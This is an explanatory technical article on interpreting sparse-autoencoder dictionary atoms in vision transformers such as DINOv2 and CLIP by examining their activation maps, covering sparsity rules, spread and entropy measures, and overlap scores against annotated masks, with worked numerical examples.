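# Interpreting sparse dictionary atoms in vision models by where and on which tokens they activate

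## Tokens, sparse codes and dictionary atoms

Sparse dictionary learning is a method for interpreting a neural network's internal activity. A network represents its input as vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers that mean little to a human reader. The method rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a large learned collection called the dictionary. Researchers hope that an atom stands for something a person could name, such as fur, a shadow or motion blur, and they call whatever it stands for a concept.

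In a vision model, an atom also has a spatial pattern. It is active (it "fires") on some parts of an image and not on others, and over many images it may favour a location, such as the left edge, or have no preferred location. These patterns can be evidence of what the atom means. The strength of that evidence depends on what the vectors contain and how the dictionary was built.

### How an image becomes 261 tokens

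The networks in question are vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Their network cuts an image of H × W pixels into HW/P² squares, each P pixels wide. It flattens each square's pixel values into a vector and multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to produce a patch token. To each patch token it adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the square's place in the grid. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token doesn't correspond to any square, and its final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

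DINOv2, a family of vision transformers from Meta, is a convenient running example. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained a model of a billion parameters on images without human labels and distilled it into smaller ones. DINOv2 divides an image into square patches 14 pixels wide, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives a 16 × 16 grid (*Scaling 4D Representations*, 2024), or 256 patch tokens. Later versions also have register tokens, which Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, introduced so that large models would stop using background patches for image-wide computation. A register starts as a learned vector and passes through every layer with the other tokens. The model discards it at the end because nothing downstream uses it. Models usually have four registers, as do the small, base and large DINOv2 models in *Do All Vision Transformers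 Need Registers?* (2026).

In DINOv2-B, the base-size model, each token is a list of 768 numbers. One image becomes 256 + 1 + 4 = 261 tokens, or about 200,000 numbers at each layer.

The layers then mix these tokens by self-attention. Each layer computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. For a given token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of all the tokens, scales the results, and turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values. A base-size transformer has 12 layers, each with 12 "heads" that do this in parallel. Each layer adds the heads' combined result to the token's existing vector. Between attention steps, a small network processes every token separately.

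Attention has no built-in preference for nearby tokens. Its weights cover all 261 tokens, so a single layer can move content from one corner of the image to the opposite one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distance in practice and found that some heads in the lowest layers attended to most of the image while others attended mostly to nearby patches. The average distance grew with depth.

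A late patch token holds some information about its own square and a good deal about the rest of the image. Darcet and colleagues took one ordinary patch token at random from each image and trained a linear classifier to predict the image's category from that token alone. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the classifier was right 65.8% of the time, against 86.0% with the class token. A square 14 pixels wide would rarely be enough to tell one breed of dog from another, so most of that accuracy must come from content that attention brought in from elsewhere. Ordinary patch tokens also keep local information, since a linear probe recovered their exact grid position in 41.7% of cases. These figures come from the giant version of DINOv2 without registers. The base model's figures would differ, but the mechanism is the same.

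### Why neurons are poor units, and what might replace them

The 768 numbers in such a mixture are hard to interpret one by one. Each is the output of one neuron, and early interpretability work tried to label each neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) explains that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and that one concept is often spread over several neurons. Also, if every concept needed its own neuron, DINOv2-B could represent at most 768 concepts, which looks far too few for a model used for fine-grained classification, segmentation and depth estimation.

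The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, which identifies concepts with directions in the 768-dimensional space. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state it precisely. An activation vector a with d numbers satisfies the hypothesis if a = zD, where D is a dictionary of c atoms, each a vector of length 1, and z is a list of c coefficients, under three conditions:

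1. Overcompleteness: c is much larger than d, so there are many more atoms than dimensions.
2. Quasi-orthogonality: the dot product of any two different atoms lies between −ε and ε for some small ε, so the atoms are almost at right angles.
3. Sparsity: at most k of the coefficients differ from zero, with k much smaller than c.

The conditions depend on one another. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. With these overlaps, taking the dot product of a with atom i gives its coefficient zᵢ plus interference, which is the sum, over every other active atom j, of zⱼ times the overlap between atoms i and j. Each overlap is at most ε, so the interference stays small when the code is sparse, with only a handful of active atoms. If thousands were active at once, the small overlaps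 could add up and swamp zᵢ.

### The factorisation and the sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis holds at least roughly, finding concepts becomes a problem of matrix factorisation. Stack the tokens of n images into a matrix A with one row per token and 768 columns. The task is to find Z and D such that

A ≈ ZD,

where D has one row per atom and Z has one row per token and one column per atom. A row of Z is the code of one token, the list of mostly zero coefficients. A column of Z holds one atom's activity on every token of every image.

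Fel and colleagues describe Z as the statistical structure of the activations, meaning which atoms are active, how often and how strongly. They describe D as the geometry of the activations, meaning which way the atoms point and how they lie relative to one another. To find where an atom fires, we need its column of Z, because the atom itself in D is just 768 numbers with no location attached.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns both matrices together. It trains only on the vision model's activations and leaves the model itself unchanged. In Stevens and colleagues' version, a token x passes through the SAE as follows.

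The encoder subtracts a learned offset from x, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and adds a second offset:

h = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc.

This gives one score per atom. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero, and what remains is the code f(x). The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its atom and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the atoms, so the decoder matrix is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂, plus a penalty on dense codes if the sparsity rule needs one. This loss sums a separate term for each token and doesn't include the token's position in the image.

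The sparsity rule varies more between studies than any other design choice. Stevens and colleagues use ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and add an L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the coefficients. The number of active atoms differs from token to token, and the researcher controls it only indirectly, through λ. TopK keeps the k largest scores of each token and discards the rest. JumpReLU zeroes every score below a threshold. BatchTopK, a variant from 2024, pools the scores of all n tokens in a training batch and keeps the n × k largest, so k is the average number of active atoms per token, and individual tokens can have more or fewer.

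In a small example, a token has two numbers instead of 768, and the dictionary has three atoms of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, and the encoder scores a token on each atom by their dot product. The token x = (3, 1) then scores 3 on d₁, 1 on d₂ and −1.8 + 0.8 = −1 on d₃. ReLU sets the negative score to zero, which gives the code (3, 1, 0). The decoder computes 3d₁ + 1d₂ = (3, 1), which reconstructs the token exactly.

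The L1 penalty pushes training toward coefficients that are a little too small. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If both coefficients shrink by 0.05, the squared error rises to 0.005 but the penalty falls to 0.39, so the total loss drops to 0.395.

Now add a weaker token, y = (0.5, 0.2), whose scores are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.14, and let k = 1.

| Rule | Code of x | Code of y | Total squared error |
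|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | 0 |
| TopK | (3, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1.04 |
| BatchTopK | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.29 |

ReLU keeps four coefficients and the other two rules keep two. BatchTopK assigns both of its coefficients to x, because 3 and 1 are the largest of the six scores. Its total error is much lower than TopK's with the same number of coefficients, but it leaves y with an empty code. A token that contains something can therefore have no active atoms if its scores are lower than others in the same batch.

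The toy dictionary also shows interference. A token equal to d₂ alone, (0, 1), scores 0.8 on d₃, even though it was made without d₃. This happens because three directions can't all be nearly perpendicular in two dimensions. Far more directions can be nearly perpendicular in 768 dimensions, and a trained encoder can use its offsets and weights to suppress much of the remaining interference.

SAEs are one of several ways to factorise A, and they scale and reconstruct well. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on DINOv2, all with dictionaries of 2,000 atoms and 90% sparsity. It scored each method by R², the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A TopK SAE reached 89.5%, while two older techniques, both variants of non-negative matrix factorisation, reached 67.4% and 55.5%.

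### The 32,000-atom dictionary of DINOv2

The most detailed study of where DINOv2's atoms fire is *Into the Rabbit Hull* (October 2025, ICLR 2026). Fel and colleagues trained an SAE on the tokens of DINOv2-B with four registers, using about 1.4 million ImageNet images for 50 passes. The dictionary has 32,000 atoms, about 42 per dimension. The encoder is a single layer with BatchTopK and k = 8. Fel and colleagues describe this as a limit of eight atoms per token, but BatchTopK in its usual form guarantees only an average of eight. The reconstruction has an R² above 88%, so the atoms fail to capture up to 12% of the variance in the tokens.

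An image has 261 tokens with eight active atoms each, or 2,088 nonzero coefficients. Even if no atom fired twice, only 2,088 of the 32,000 atoms would be active, so at least 93% of the dictionary is inactive in an average image. Over the whole dataset, an atom fires about 91,000 times on average, or on one token in 4,000.

Eight active atoms per token is low for the field. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released an open-source toolkit and more than 80 SAEs for vision models, many of them for CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images paired with captions. Their ReLU SAEs needed 500 or more active atoms per patch. Even their TopK SAEs with k at 64 or 128 had atoms that mixed several meanings, so the team suggested that vision may need a higher k. The comparison with DINOv2 is loose because the models differ, many of the CLIP SAEs had a very weak sparsity penalty, and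 the CLIP SAEs trained for one pass over ImageNet instead of 50. Still, the researcher largely decides how many atoms are active on a token, and an atom that covers a tenth of an image at k = 8 might cover much more, or split into several atoms, under another setting.

The DINOv2 dictionary is unusual in requiring each atom to lie in the convex hull of real activations. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Each atom is therefore a weighted average of token vectors that the model actually produced for images.

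*Archetypal SAE* aims to make dictionaries more stable across training runs. Fel and colleagues first trained ordinary SAEs several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They matched the atoms of two runs to maximize their average cosine similarity and used that average as a stability score, where 1 means the dictionaries are identical. TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored 0.54. The second most important atom for the category "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in another; the nearest had a cosine similarity of 0.58. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues read the score as half the atoms recurring and half being new, though an average of 0.54 would also fit a dictionary in which every atom changes moderately. In either case, an atom whose activations have been carefully described might not recur in the next training run.

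Ordinary SAEs drift like this because their atoms can point anywhere, including in directions where no activation lies, and many different sets of atoms reconstruct the data about equally well. Restricting atoms to blends of the data removes most of that freedom. Optimising blends over hundreds of millions of tokens is infeasible, so the method approximates the tokens with k-means cluster centres, keeps the centres fixed, and trains only the blending weights. *Archetypal SAE* used 32,000 centres and *Into the Rabbit Hull* used 128,000. Cluster centres are averages, so their hull lies inside the hull of the tokens and misses its extremes. A relaxed variant compensates by allowing each atom to lie a short distance outside the centres' hull.

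On DINOv2, the relaxed variant had a stability score of 0.93 and an R² of 89.3%, which was practically the same as the TopK SAE's R². Its atoms were also much closer to real activations, with a distance score of 0.06 compared with 0.55 for the TopK SAE. These measurements come from dictionaries of 2,000 atoms, a sixteenth the size of the dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. That paper describes the strict form of the constraint, without the relaxation.

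Atoms can be reproducible without being the right ones. In an image classifier, some of the directions that matter are known, because the final layer has one weight vector per category. *Archetypal SAE* finds the atom closest to each of these vectors and averages the similarities. For a supervised vision transformer, with dictionaries of 32,000 atoms, the average was 0.29 under an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.50 under the best relaxed variant. This is a clear improvement, but still only half the similarity of a perfect match.

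The finished dictionary meets two of the linear representation hypothesis's three conditions by design, because the researchers chose 32,000 atoms and eight active ones. The third, quasi-orthogonality, depended on training, and the dictionary fits it poorly. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues found more pairs of atoms that overlap strongly than among random directions. They also found pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as an atom for white shirts and one for black shirts. The opposite pairs are not very surprising, because the coefficients cannot be negative, so an axis with two meaningful ends needs an atom at each end. Fel and colleagues take the overlaps as a sign that DINOv2's representations have more structure than the hypothesis allows. That may be so, but some of the overlap probably comes from the convex-hull constraint on the atoms. In *Archetypal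 SAE*'s comparison, a score for overlap between atoms was 0.73 for the TopK SAE and 0.97 for the convex-hull variant on the same model.

The evidence does support one prediction of the hypothesis, that atoms do not correspond to single neurons. The Hoyer score measures how far a vector concentrates on a few of its coordinates. It is 1 for a vector with a single nonzero number and about 0.2 for a random one. The DINOv2 atoms score slightly above random and far below 1, so a typical atom uses a large share of the 768 neurons.

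### Which tokens the autoencoder trains on

An SAE accepts any vector of the right length, and studies differ in which vectors they use. This choice limits what researchers can later ask about where an atom activates.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* trained one dictionary on all 261 tokens of every image, so we can ask how an atom's activity divides among patch, class and register tokens. However, patches make up 98% of the rows of A, registers 1.5% and the class token 0.4%. An atom that improves only the class token's reconstruction can therefore reduce the training loss very little, so a count of atoms by token type partly reflects these proportions.

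Stevens and colleagues trained their dictionary only on randomly sampled patch tokens, leaving out class and register tokens. This suits their aim of finding a visual feature in particular patches and suppressing it. One could still run a class token through the encoder, but the resulting code would be hard to interpret because the atoms were never trained to reconstruct class tokens.

Joseph and colleagues trained separate sets of CLIP autoencoders on all tokens, on the class token alone and on patches alone, so the results can be compared directly. Each set covered all 12 layers, with 49,152 atoms per autoencoder. In the all-token set, the class token had about 40 active atoms after the first layer and about 1,190 after the last, while the average over all tokens rose only from about 1,110 to 1,405. In the autoencoders trained on the class token alone, 4% of the atoms ever fired on the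 first layer's output, and nearly all of them did on the last layer's. One would expect this of a token that starts as the same vector for every image and takes up content layer by layer.

For patches, Joseph and colleagues report the opposite trend, with fewer atoms in use in the deeper layers, and suggest that information moves from the patches to the class token. But the share of patch atoms in use changed unevenly, from 45% after the second layer to 100% after the eleventh and 56% after the last. The sparsity penalty was also several hundred times as large at the eleventh layer as at the last. The evidence for the class-token trend is much stronger.

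The remaining option is to pool all the tokens of an image into a single vector before the SAE. *Archetypal SAE* does this in one of its tests, using artificial images that each combine four objects from a known set. The test measures whether each object gets its own atom. For DINOv2, the convex-hull SAE reached 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for a TopK SAE. A pooled vector is enough for this test because only the presence of an object matters. But with one code per image, Z has no separate rows for the tokens, so we can't measure where an atom activates.

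## An atom's activation map in a single image

An atom's activation map for an image is its column of Z, restricted to that image's rows. For DINOv2-B, the 256 patch-token coefficients form a 16 × 16 grid that matches the patches' positions in the image. The other five coefficients, from the class token and the registers, have no position in the image and need to be listed separately.

The map is a grid laid over the photograph, with each square coloured according to its coefficient. It is coarse because each coefficient covers a square 14 pixels wide. Interpolating between squares smooths the map but adds no information.

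### A model with nothing but a grid

An atom's activation map is simplest when every vector the SAE encodes has a location in the image. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on four blocks of layers in SDXL Turbo, which generates images from written prompts. Each block works on a 16 × 16 grid with one vector per location and no class or register tokens, so an atom's map is a 16 × 16 array that includes all its activations. Each block has one encoder, with a dictionary of 5,120 atoms, that processes all 256 locations in the same way. The encoder's input is the block's output minus the block's input, so a map shows where the block adds an atom's direction to the image.

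In an image generator, researchers can edit an atom's activation map as well as read it. Surkov and colleagues select a region, add a multiple of the atom to the activation vectors there, and let the model finish the image. To test such edits, they generated pairs of images from the same random noise and from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. A segmentation model outlined the two animals. The team then subtracted some of the atoms active inside one outline, added some from the other, and ran the generation again, which produced an animal with features of both. Over nearly 300 pairs in nine categories of edit, they found that atoms allowed finer control than single neurons or whole activation vectors.

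In this model, an atom's coefficient at a location affects the image the model generates. The map doesn't show what caused the atom to activate there, because attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, as in DINOv2, and also from the words of the prompt.

If a dictionary has only one code per image, finding which part of the image an atom responds to requires a separate method. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the class tokens of DINOv2 and CLIP. To show which part of a whale photograph an atom responded to, they had to compute a relevancy map, which estimates how much each region of the image contributed to the activation.

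### PatchSAE: from patches to images, classes and datasets

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary for CLIP called PatchSAE and developed a procedure for reading its maps. Their version of CLIP divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and adds a class token, for 197 tokens in total. The SAE has 49,152 atoms and uses ReLU with an L1 penalty. They trained it on the output of the eleventh of the model's twelve layers, using all 197 tokens.

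To find out what an atom might stand for, Lim and colleagues encode every token of every image, average the atom's coefficients over the patches of each image, and keep the images with the highest averages. A person then looks through these reference images for something in common. To see where the atom activates within one image, the team uses its activation map, the atom's coefficients across the patches, as a soft mask. They multiply the pixels of each patch by its coefficient, so patches where the coefficient is zero turn black. In one photograph, the mask left only the yellow flowers visible.

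For larger units, activation is a count of active patches instead of an average. A patch is active if its coefficient exceeds a small threshold τ. The image-level activation is the number of active patches in the image, and the class-level and dataset-level activations are the sums of these counts over all images in the class or dataset.

Both the average and the count discard position, so an atom that fires on the top row and one that fires on the bottom row can get identical values. The average also mixes strength with area, while the count ignores strength. Suppose an atom fires on 4 patches of image A with a coefficient of 10, and on 60 patches of image B with a coefficient of 0.5. Averaged over 196 patches, A ranks higher, with 0.20 to B's 0.15. By count, B ranks higher, with 60 patches to A's 4. An atom's reference images can therefore differ from the images where its image-level activation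 is highest.

The class total doesn't show how an atom's activity is spread across images. An atom that fires on 100 patches in one hen picture and none in the other 49 has the same total as an atom that fires on two patches in each of the 50. The dataset total doesn't show the spread across classes either, so an atom for hens can have the same total as one for a texture that appears in every class.

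Averaging over a whole image can also rank background atoms above the atoms for a small object. Suppose a horse fills 10% of the patches, a horse atom activates at 2 on those patches, and a grass atom activates at 0.5 on the other 90%. Over the whole image, the horse atom averages 0.2 and the grass atom 0.45, but inside the horse they average 2 and 0. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) searches SDXL Turbo for the atoms that represent a named object, and avoids this problem by outlining the object with a segmentation model and averaging only over the patches inside the outline.

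Lim and colleagues compared two images from ImageNet's "hen" class that differed in style and background. An atom for hens was active on the relevant parts of both images, while atoms for "yellow" and "net" were each active in only one. The example shows how maps separate the contents of an image, but it is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole because the team picked three interpretable atoms from the ten most active in each image.

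### How much of an image an atom covers

Within-image spread is the extent of an atom's activity in a single image where it fires. The simplest measure is the share of patches active:

share = (number of patches with coefficient above τ) / N,

where N is the number of patches. This is PatchSAE's image-level count divided by 196. The alternative is to take the entropy of the map. Divide each patch's coefficient hⱼ by the sum of all the patch coefficients to get pⱼ, so that the values add up to 1, and compute

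H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

The entropy H is 0 if a single patch holds all the activity, and ln N if the activity is equal across all N patches. Its exponential, e^H, is easier to read because it is an effective number of patches. For four equally active patches, it is exactly 4. If one patch holds 97% of the activity and three others hold 1% each, all four still count as active in the share, but e^H is about 1.2. Weak activity just above the threshold therefore affects the share much more than the entropy.

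Neither measure depends on how the patches are arranged. Four patches in a block and four in the corners of the image have the same share and the same entropy, so an atom can be sparse without being compact. Detecting compactness requires another measure, such as the average distance between active patches or the number of separate regions they form.

The entropy of a single map differs from two other entropies in this literature. Lim and colleagues report a label entropy, which measures how evenly an atom's activity divides among ImageNet's classes and contains no spatial information. Footprint entropy comes from maps averaged over a dataset, so an atom whose map is compact in every image can still have a footprint that covers the whole grid.

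The sparsity setting affects the average spread of the atoms active in an image. If each patch has k active atoms on average and the whole image uses m different atoms, an active atom covers k/m of the patches on average. With k = 8 and m = 200, that is 4% of the image. If a researcher doubles k and the image still uses 200 atoms, the average rises to 8%. It is therefore safest to compare spread between atoms of the same dictionary.

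### Overlap with annotated masks

Spread measures how much of an image an atom covers. To check whether the atom covers the right part, researchers compare its map with a mask, a set of pixels that people have marked as belonging to an object. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the map and mask overlap divided by the area that at least one of them covers. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they don't overlap.

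In the following 4 × 4 grid, the numbers are one atom's coefficients, and bold type marks the six patches of an object.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **2.0** | **1.5** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **1.0** | **0.5** | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | **0** | **0** | 0.2 |

With a threshold of zero, five patches (31%) are active. The effective number of patches is 4.0 because the weak corner patch contributes little. Four of the five active patches lie on the object. The union contains 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 patches, so the IoU is 4/7, or 0.57.

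The IoU depends on the threshold. At 0.3 the stray patch drops out, and the IoU rises to 4/6 = 0.67. At 0.8 only the three strongest patches remain, and it falls to 3/6 = 0.50.

An imperfect score can have several causes. If a dog covers six patches and its head covers two of them, an atom that detects the head perfectly scores only 0.33 against the mask for "dog". Another atom that covers the whole dog and an equal area of background scores 0.50. Reporting the fraction of the atom's activity that lies on the object and the fraction of the object that the atom covers helps distinguish these cases. The head detector scores 100% on the first and 33% on the second, while the other atom scores 50% and 100%.

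The IoU also depends on which images are included and how their results are combined. Suppose that in a second image the object fills one patch and the atom fires only on a different one, so the IoU is 0/2. Averaging this with the first image's 4/7 gives 0.29. Adding up the intersections and unions before dividing gives 4/9, or 0.44, because large objects then carry more weight. Leaving out images that don't contain the object inflates the score of an atom that fires everywhere.

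Researchers also have to bring the mask and the map to the same resolution. Baker reduces the mask to the grid by majority vote, so a patch belongs to the object if more than half of its pixels do. This can make thin objects disappear. An upright pole six pixels wide never fills more than 43% of a patch 14 pixels wide, so it gets no patches.

The method comes from work on single neurons in convolutional networks, an older type of vision model. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) enlarged each neuron's map to the size of the image by interpolation and kept the regions where activation was in the neuron's top 0.5%. They compared these regions with masks for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For each concept, they divided the total intersection across the dataset by the total union to get the IoU, and counted the neuron as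 a detector if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

That cut-off looks very low partly because thresholded maps are small. A neuron's map covers only about 0.5% of the total image area, so its IoU with a concept that covers 5% can't exceed about 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Human raters agreed with 71% of the labels for interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer of one network, but only 37% in the first.

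*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in the network with the best results, only a small fraction of neurons exceed the 4% overlap cut-off. It also argues that overlap doesn't establish a function, since removing a neuron might leave the network's handling of the concept unchanged. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still used the cut-off to count 407 interpretable detectors in a small image classifier, covering 269 concepts, 165 of them scenes. In Bau and colleagues' annotations, a scene label such as "kitchen" applies to the whole image. A detector can therefore pass by firing on a little over 4% of the area of kitchen photographs, wherever that area lies, as long as it doesn't fire on other images. Such a match is evidence about which images activate the detector, but not about where in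 them it fires.

The labels limit the method in another way. Bau and colleagues merged annotations that differed only by position, so "left front leg" became "leg". An atom that fired only on legs at the left of the image would lose some overlap with "leg", and we couldn't tell why from the labels. An atom for something nobody annotated, such as motion blur, also scores badly, even if it fires consistently.

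### Atoms compared with human annotations

The best recent test of individual maps uses DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on 100 million patch tokens from ImageNet. They resized each image to give a 16 × 16 grid of patches and discarded the class token. They tested the atoms on ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with masks for 150 classes, which was not used to train the SAEs. For each class, they chose the atom that best predicted it in the training images and scored that atom on separate validation images.

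The score was average precision, which needs no threshold. All patches are ranked by the atom's coefficient, from highest to lowest. At each patch that belongs to the class, precision is the fraction of patches up to that point that also belong to it, and the score is the average of these fractions. The table gives the mean score over the 150 classes and the share of classes whose atom scored at least 0.3. Purity is the share of correct patches among an atom's 16 strongest.

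| Method | Mean average precision | Classes at 0.3 or above | Purity of top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clusters | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.313 | 41.7% | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.319 | 45.0% | 0.808 |

A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once, so its earliest atoms must reconstruct the token on their own and tend to be general. Both SAEs did far better than the older methods. The k-means cluster that best matched "person" activated on roads. K-means did worse partly because it assigns each patch to only one of 16,384 clusters, so no single cluster can cover much of a common class.

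Interpreting atoms from their top examples can be misleading, because an atom's strongest patches can look clean while most of the class lies outside its map. In the purity column, k-means beats the ordinary SAE, even though its average precision is a tenth as high.

An average precision of 0.32 still means many errors, and more than half of the classes had no atom that reached 0.3. Stevens and colleagues got better results on fish anatomy, training a Matryoshka SAE on 56,300 photographs of fish and testing it on ten annotated body parts, including the eye and the dorsal fin. The mean average precision was 0.61, and nine of the ten parts reached 0.3. Parts that covered more patches were easier to recover. The fish photographs are also much more alike than ADE20K's scenes, which probably helped.

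These numbers describe only the best atom for each class. Most of the 16,384 atoms don't affect the score, so it can't be used to estimate how many have a nameable location. Reconstruction accuracy did not predict map quality. The Matryoshka SAE had the best maps but left 70% of the variance in the tokens unexplained, compared with 46% for the ReLU SAE.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, start from the atoms instead of the classes. CFM is a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 atoms, about 12 of them active per patch, trained on CLIP's patch tokens. Because these tokens are noisy, they first smooth them by averaging each one with those of other patches that DINO, an ancestor of DINOv2, represents as similar. For each atom, they then find the annotated part that its active region overlaps most. The resulting locality score was 44.3% on PartImageNet, a dataset of object parts, and 44.5%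 on COCO-Stuff, which labels both objects and backgrounds. They report a clear improvement over PatchSAE and another earlier method.

Some of this locality comes from the smoothing, which makes patches of the same object more alike before the SAE receives them, so the atoms tend to fill coherent regions. The score depends on CLIP, DINO and the dictionary together, and doesn't show that atoms learned from CLIP alone are as local. Taking the best match among many parts also raises the score. The 44% isn't comparable with Bau and colleagues' 4%, because the thresholds and masks differ.

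Together, CFM's codes preserve location well. When Wittenmayer and colleagues rebuilt the patch tokens from the codes and used them to label every region of an image, the average IoU over eight benchmarks was 41.3%, against 41.4% for the smoothed CLIP features without a dictionary. But this only shows that the atoms active on a patch jointly identify its contents. Each atom's map could still be incomplete if several atoms together cover the same content. In a user study of about 1,000 atoms, people saw each atom's top images with the active regions marked and rated more than half of the atoms mostly or completely consistent, though the k-means result is a reason for some caution about ratings of top examples.

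*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that examines how atoms are matched to concepts. It uses SAEs trained on one CLIP or DINOv2 embedding per image and compares their atoms with labels for whole images, such as "spotted breast" for a bird or "umbrella" for a street scene. The benchmark has no masks or maps, but three of its results matter for work that uses them.

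Some matches arise by chance, and larger dictionaries produce more of them. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE's matching score rises with the number of atoms, so they subtract this untrained score from the trained SAE's score. Overlap scores that pick the best atom for each mask need a similar control. The DINOv3 study selects atoms on one set of images and scores them on another, which gives some protection against chance matches.

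Groups of up to three atoms also matched the labels better than single atoms. Groups probably match better for maps too. If one atom covers the left half of an object and another covers the right half, each has an IoU of 0.50 with the object, but together they match it perfectly. A low score for the best single atom can therefore mean that the dictionary splits the concept across several atoms. Even groups of atoms scored well below ordinary classifiers trained on the embeddings, so the atoms recover only part of what the embeddings contain.

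A good match with a concept's labels doesn't guarantee that an atom responds to the concept. Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird, or to remove one object from a scene, and checked whether the matched atoms switched on or off accordingly. For TopK SAEs on birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 atoms, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. An atom can match "umbrella" because it responds to wet streets. An activation map would reveal this mistake because the active patches would lie on the road, but it can't distinguish an object from something that always occupies the same patches.

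### Border atoms and the meaning of "local"

All these comparisons start from concepts that people have already annotated. One can also start from a task and ask which atoms it uses. Fel and colleagues did this for DINOv2 with linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply a token by a matrix of weights. If W has one row of weights per output, the probe computes Y = AWᵀ. Since A ≈ ZD, this is roughly

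Y ≈ Z(DWᵀ).

The entry of DWᵀ for atom i and output j is the dot product of the atom with that output's weights. It measures how much one unit of the atom adds to the output. Multiplying it by the atom's average coefficient over all tokens, E(zᵢ), gives the atom's average contribution. The sum of these contributions over all atoms is E(Z)DWᵀ, which is the probe's average output apart from reconstruction error. The individual contributions are importance scores for ranking the atoms. Fel and colleagues cite a theorem that, for linear models, this score is optimal by the usual tests, which delete or insert concepts and measure how the output changes.

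Importance is averaged over all tokens, so atoms that fire often tend to rank higher. Suppose atom p fires on one patch in 1,000 with a coefficient of 5, and each unit adds 4 to the score for "rabbit". Its importance is 0.005 × 4 = 0.02. Atom q fires on every patch at 0.5, and each unit adds 0.1, so its importance is 0.05. Atom q ranks higher even though it adds the same amount everywhere and so can't help distinguish a rabbit patch from any other. A high rank means that an atom contributes a lot to the output on average, but the atom may not be useful for the task. Averaging also removes the information about where an atom fires, which has to come from the maps of the selected atoms.

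For classification, some of the leading atoms fire outside the object that drives them. For segmentation, where the probe assigns a category to each patch, Fel and colleagues found that all of the top 50 atoms instead fire in narrow bands along the outlines of objects, such as animal ears, towers or the spines of a sea urchin. These border atoms also point in more similar directions than randomly chosen atoms and form a tight cluster in a two-dimensional plot of the dictionary. The importance score alone doesn't explain why contours matter so much to the probe. One possibility is that patches on a contour contain parts of two categories and are the hardest to assign.

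This description is based on how the maps look. One could test it by drawing a thin band around each annotated object and using the band as the mask for the overlap score. Using the whole object as the mask would be misleading. If an atom fires exactly on the outermost ring of patches in a square object m patches wide, it covers 4(m − 1) of the object's m² patches. For an object 3 patches wide, the IoU is 8/9, or 0.89, so the atom looks like an excellent object detector. The IoU drops to 0.56 at 6 patches and 0.36 at 10. An IoU that falls steadily as objects grow is a sign of a border atom, but averaging over objects of all sizes would hide this pattern.

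Border atoms are local by the measures of spread. In a 16 × 16 grid, the border of an object 6 patches wide and 6 patches high covers 20 of the 256 patches, or 8%. But their activations probably also depend on what lies outside the active patches. A patch 14 pixels wide may contain an edge, but it often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether that edge is the outline of an animal, a stripe in its fur or a shadow on the ground. For an atom to fire only on outlines, the model has to use information from the surrounding patches.

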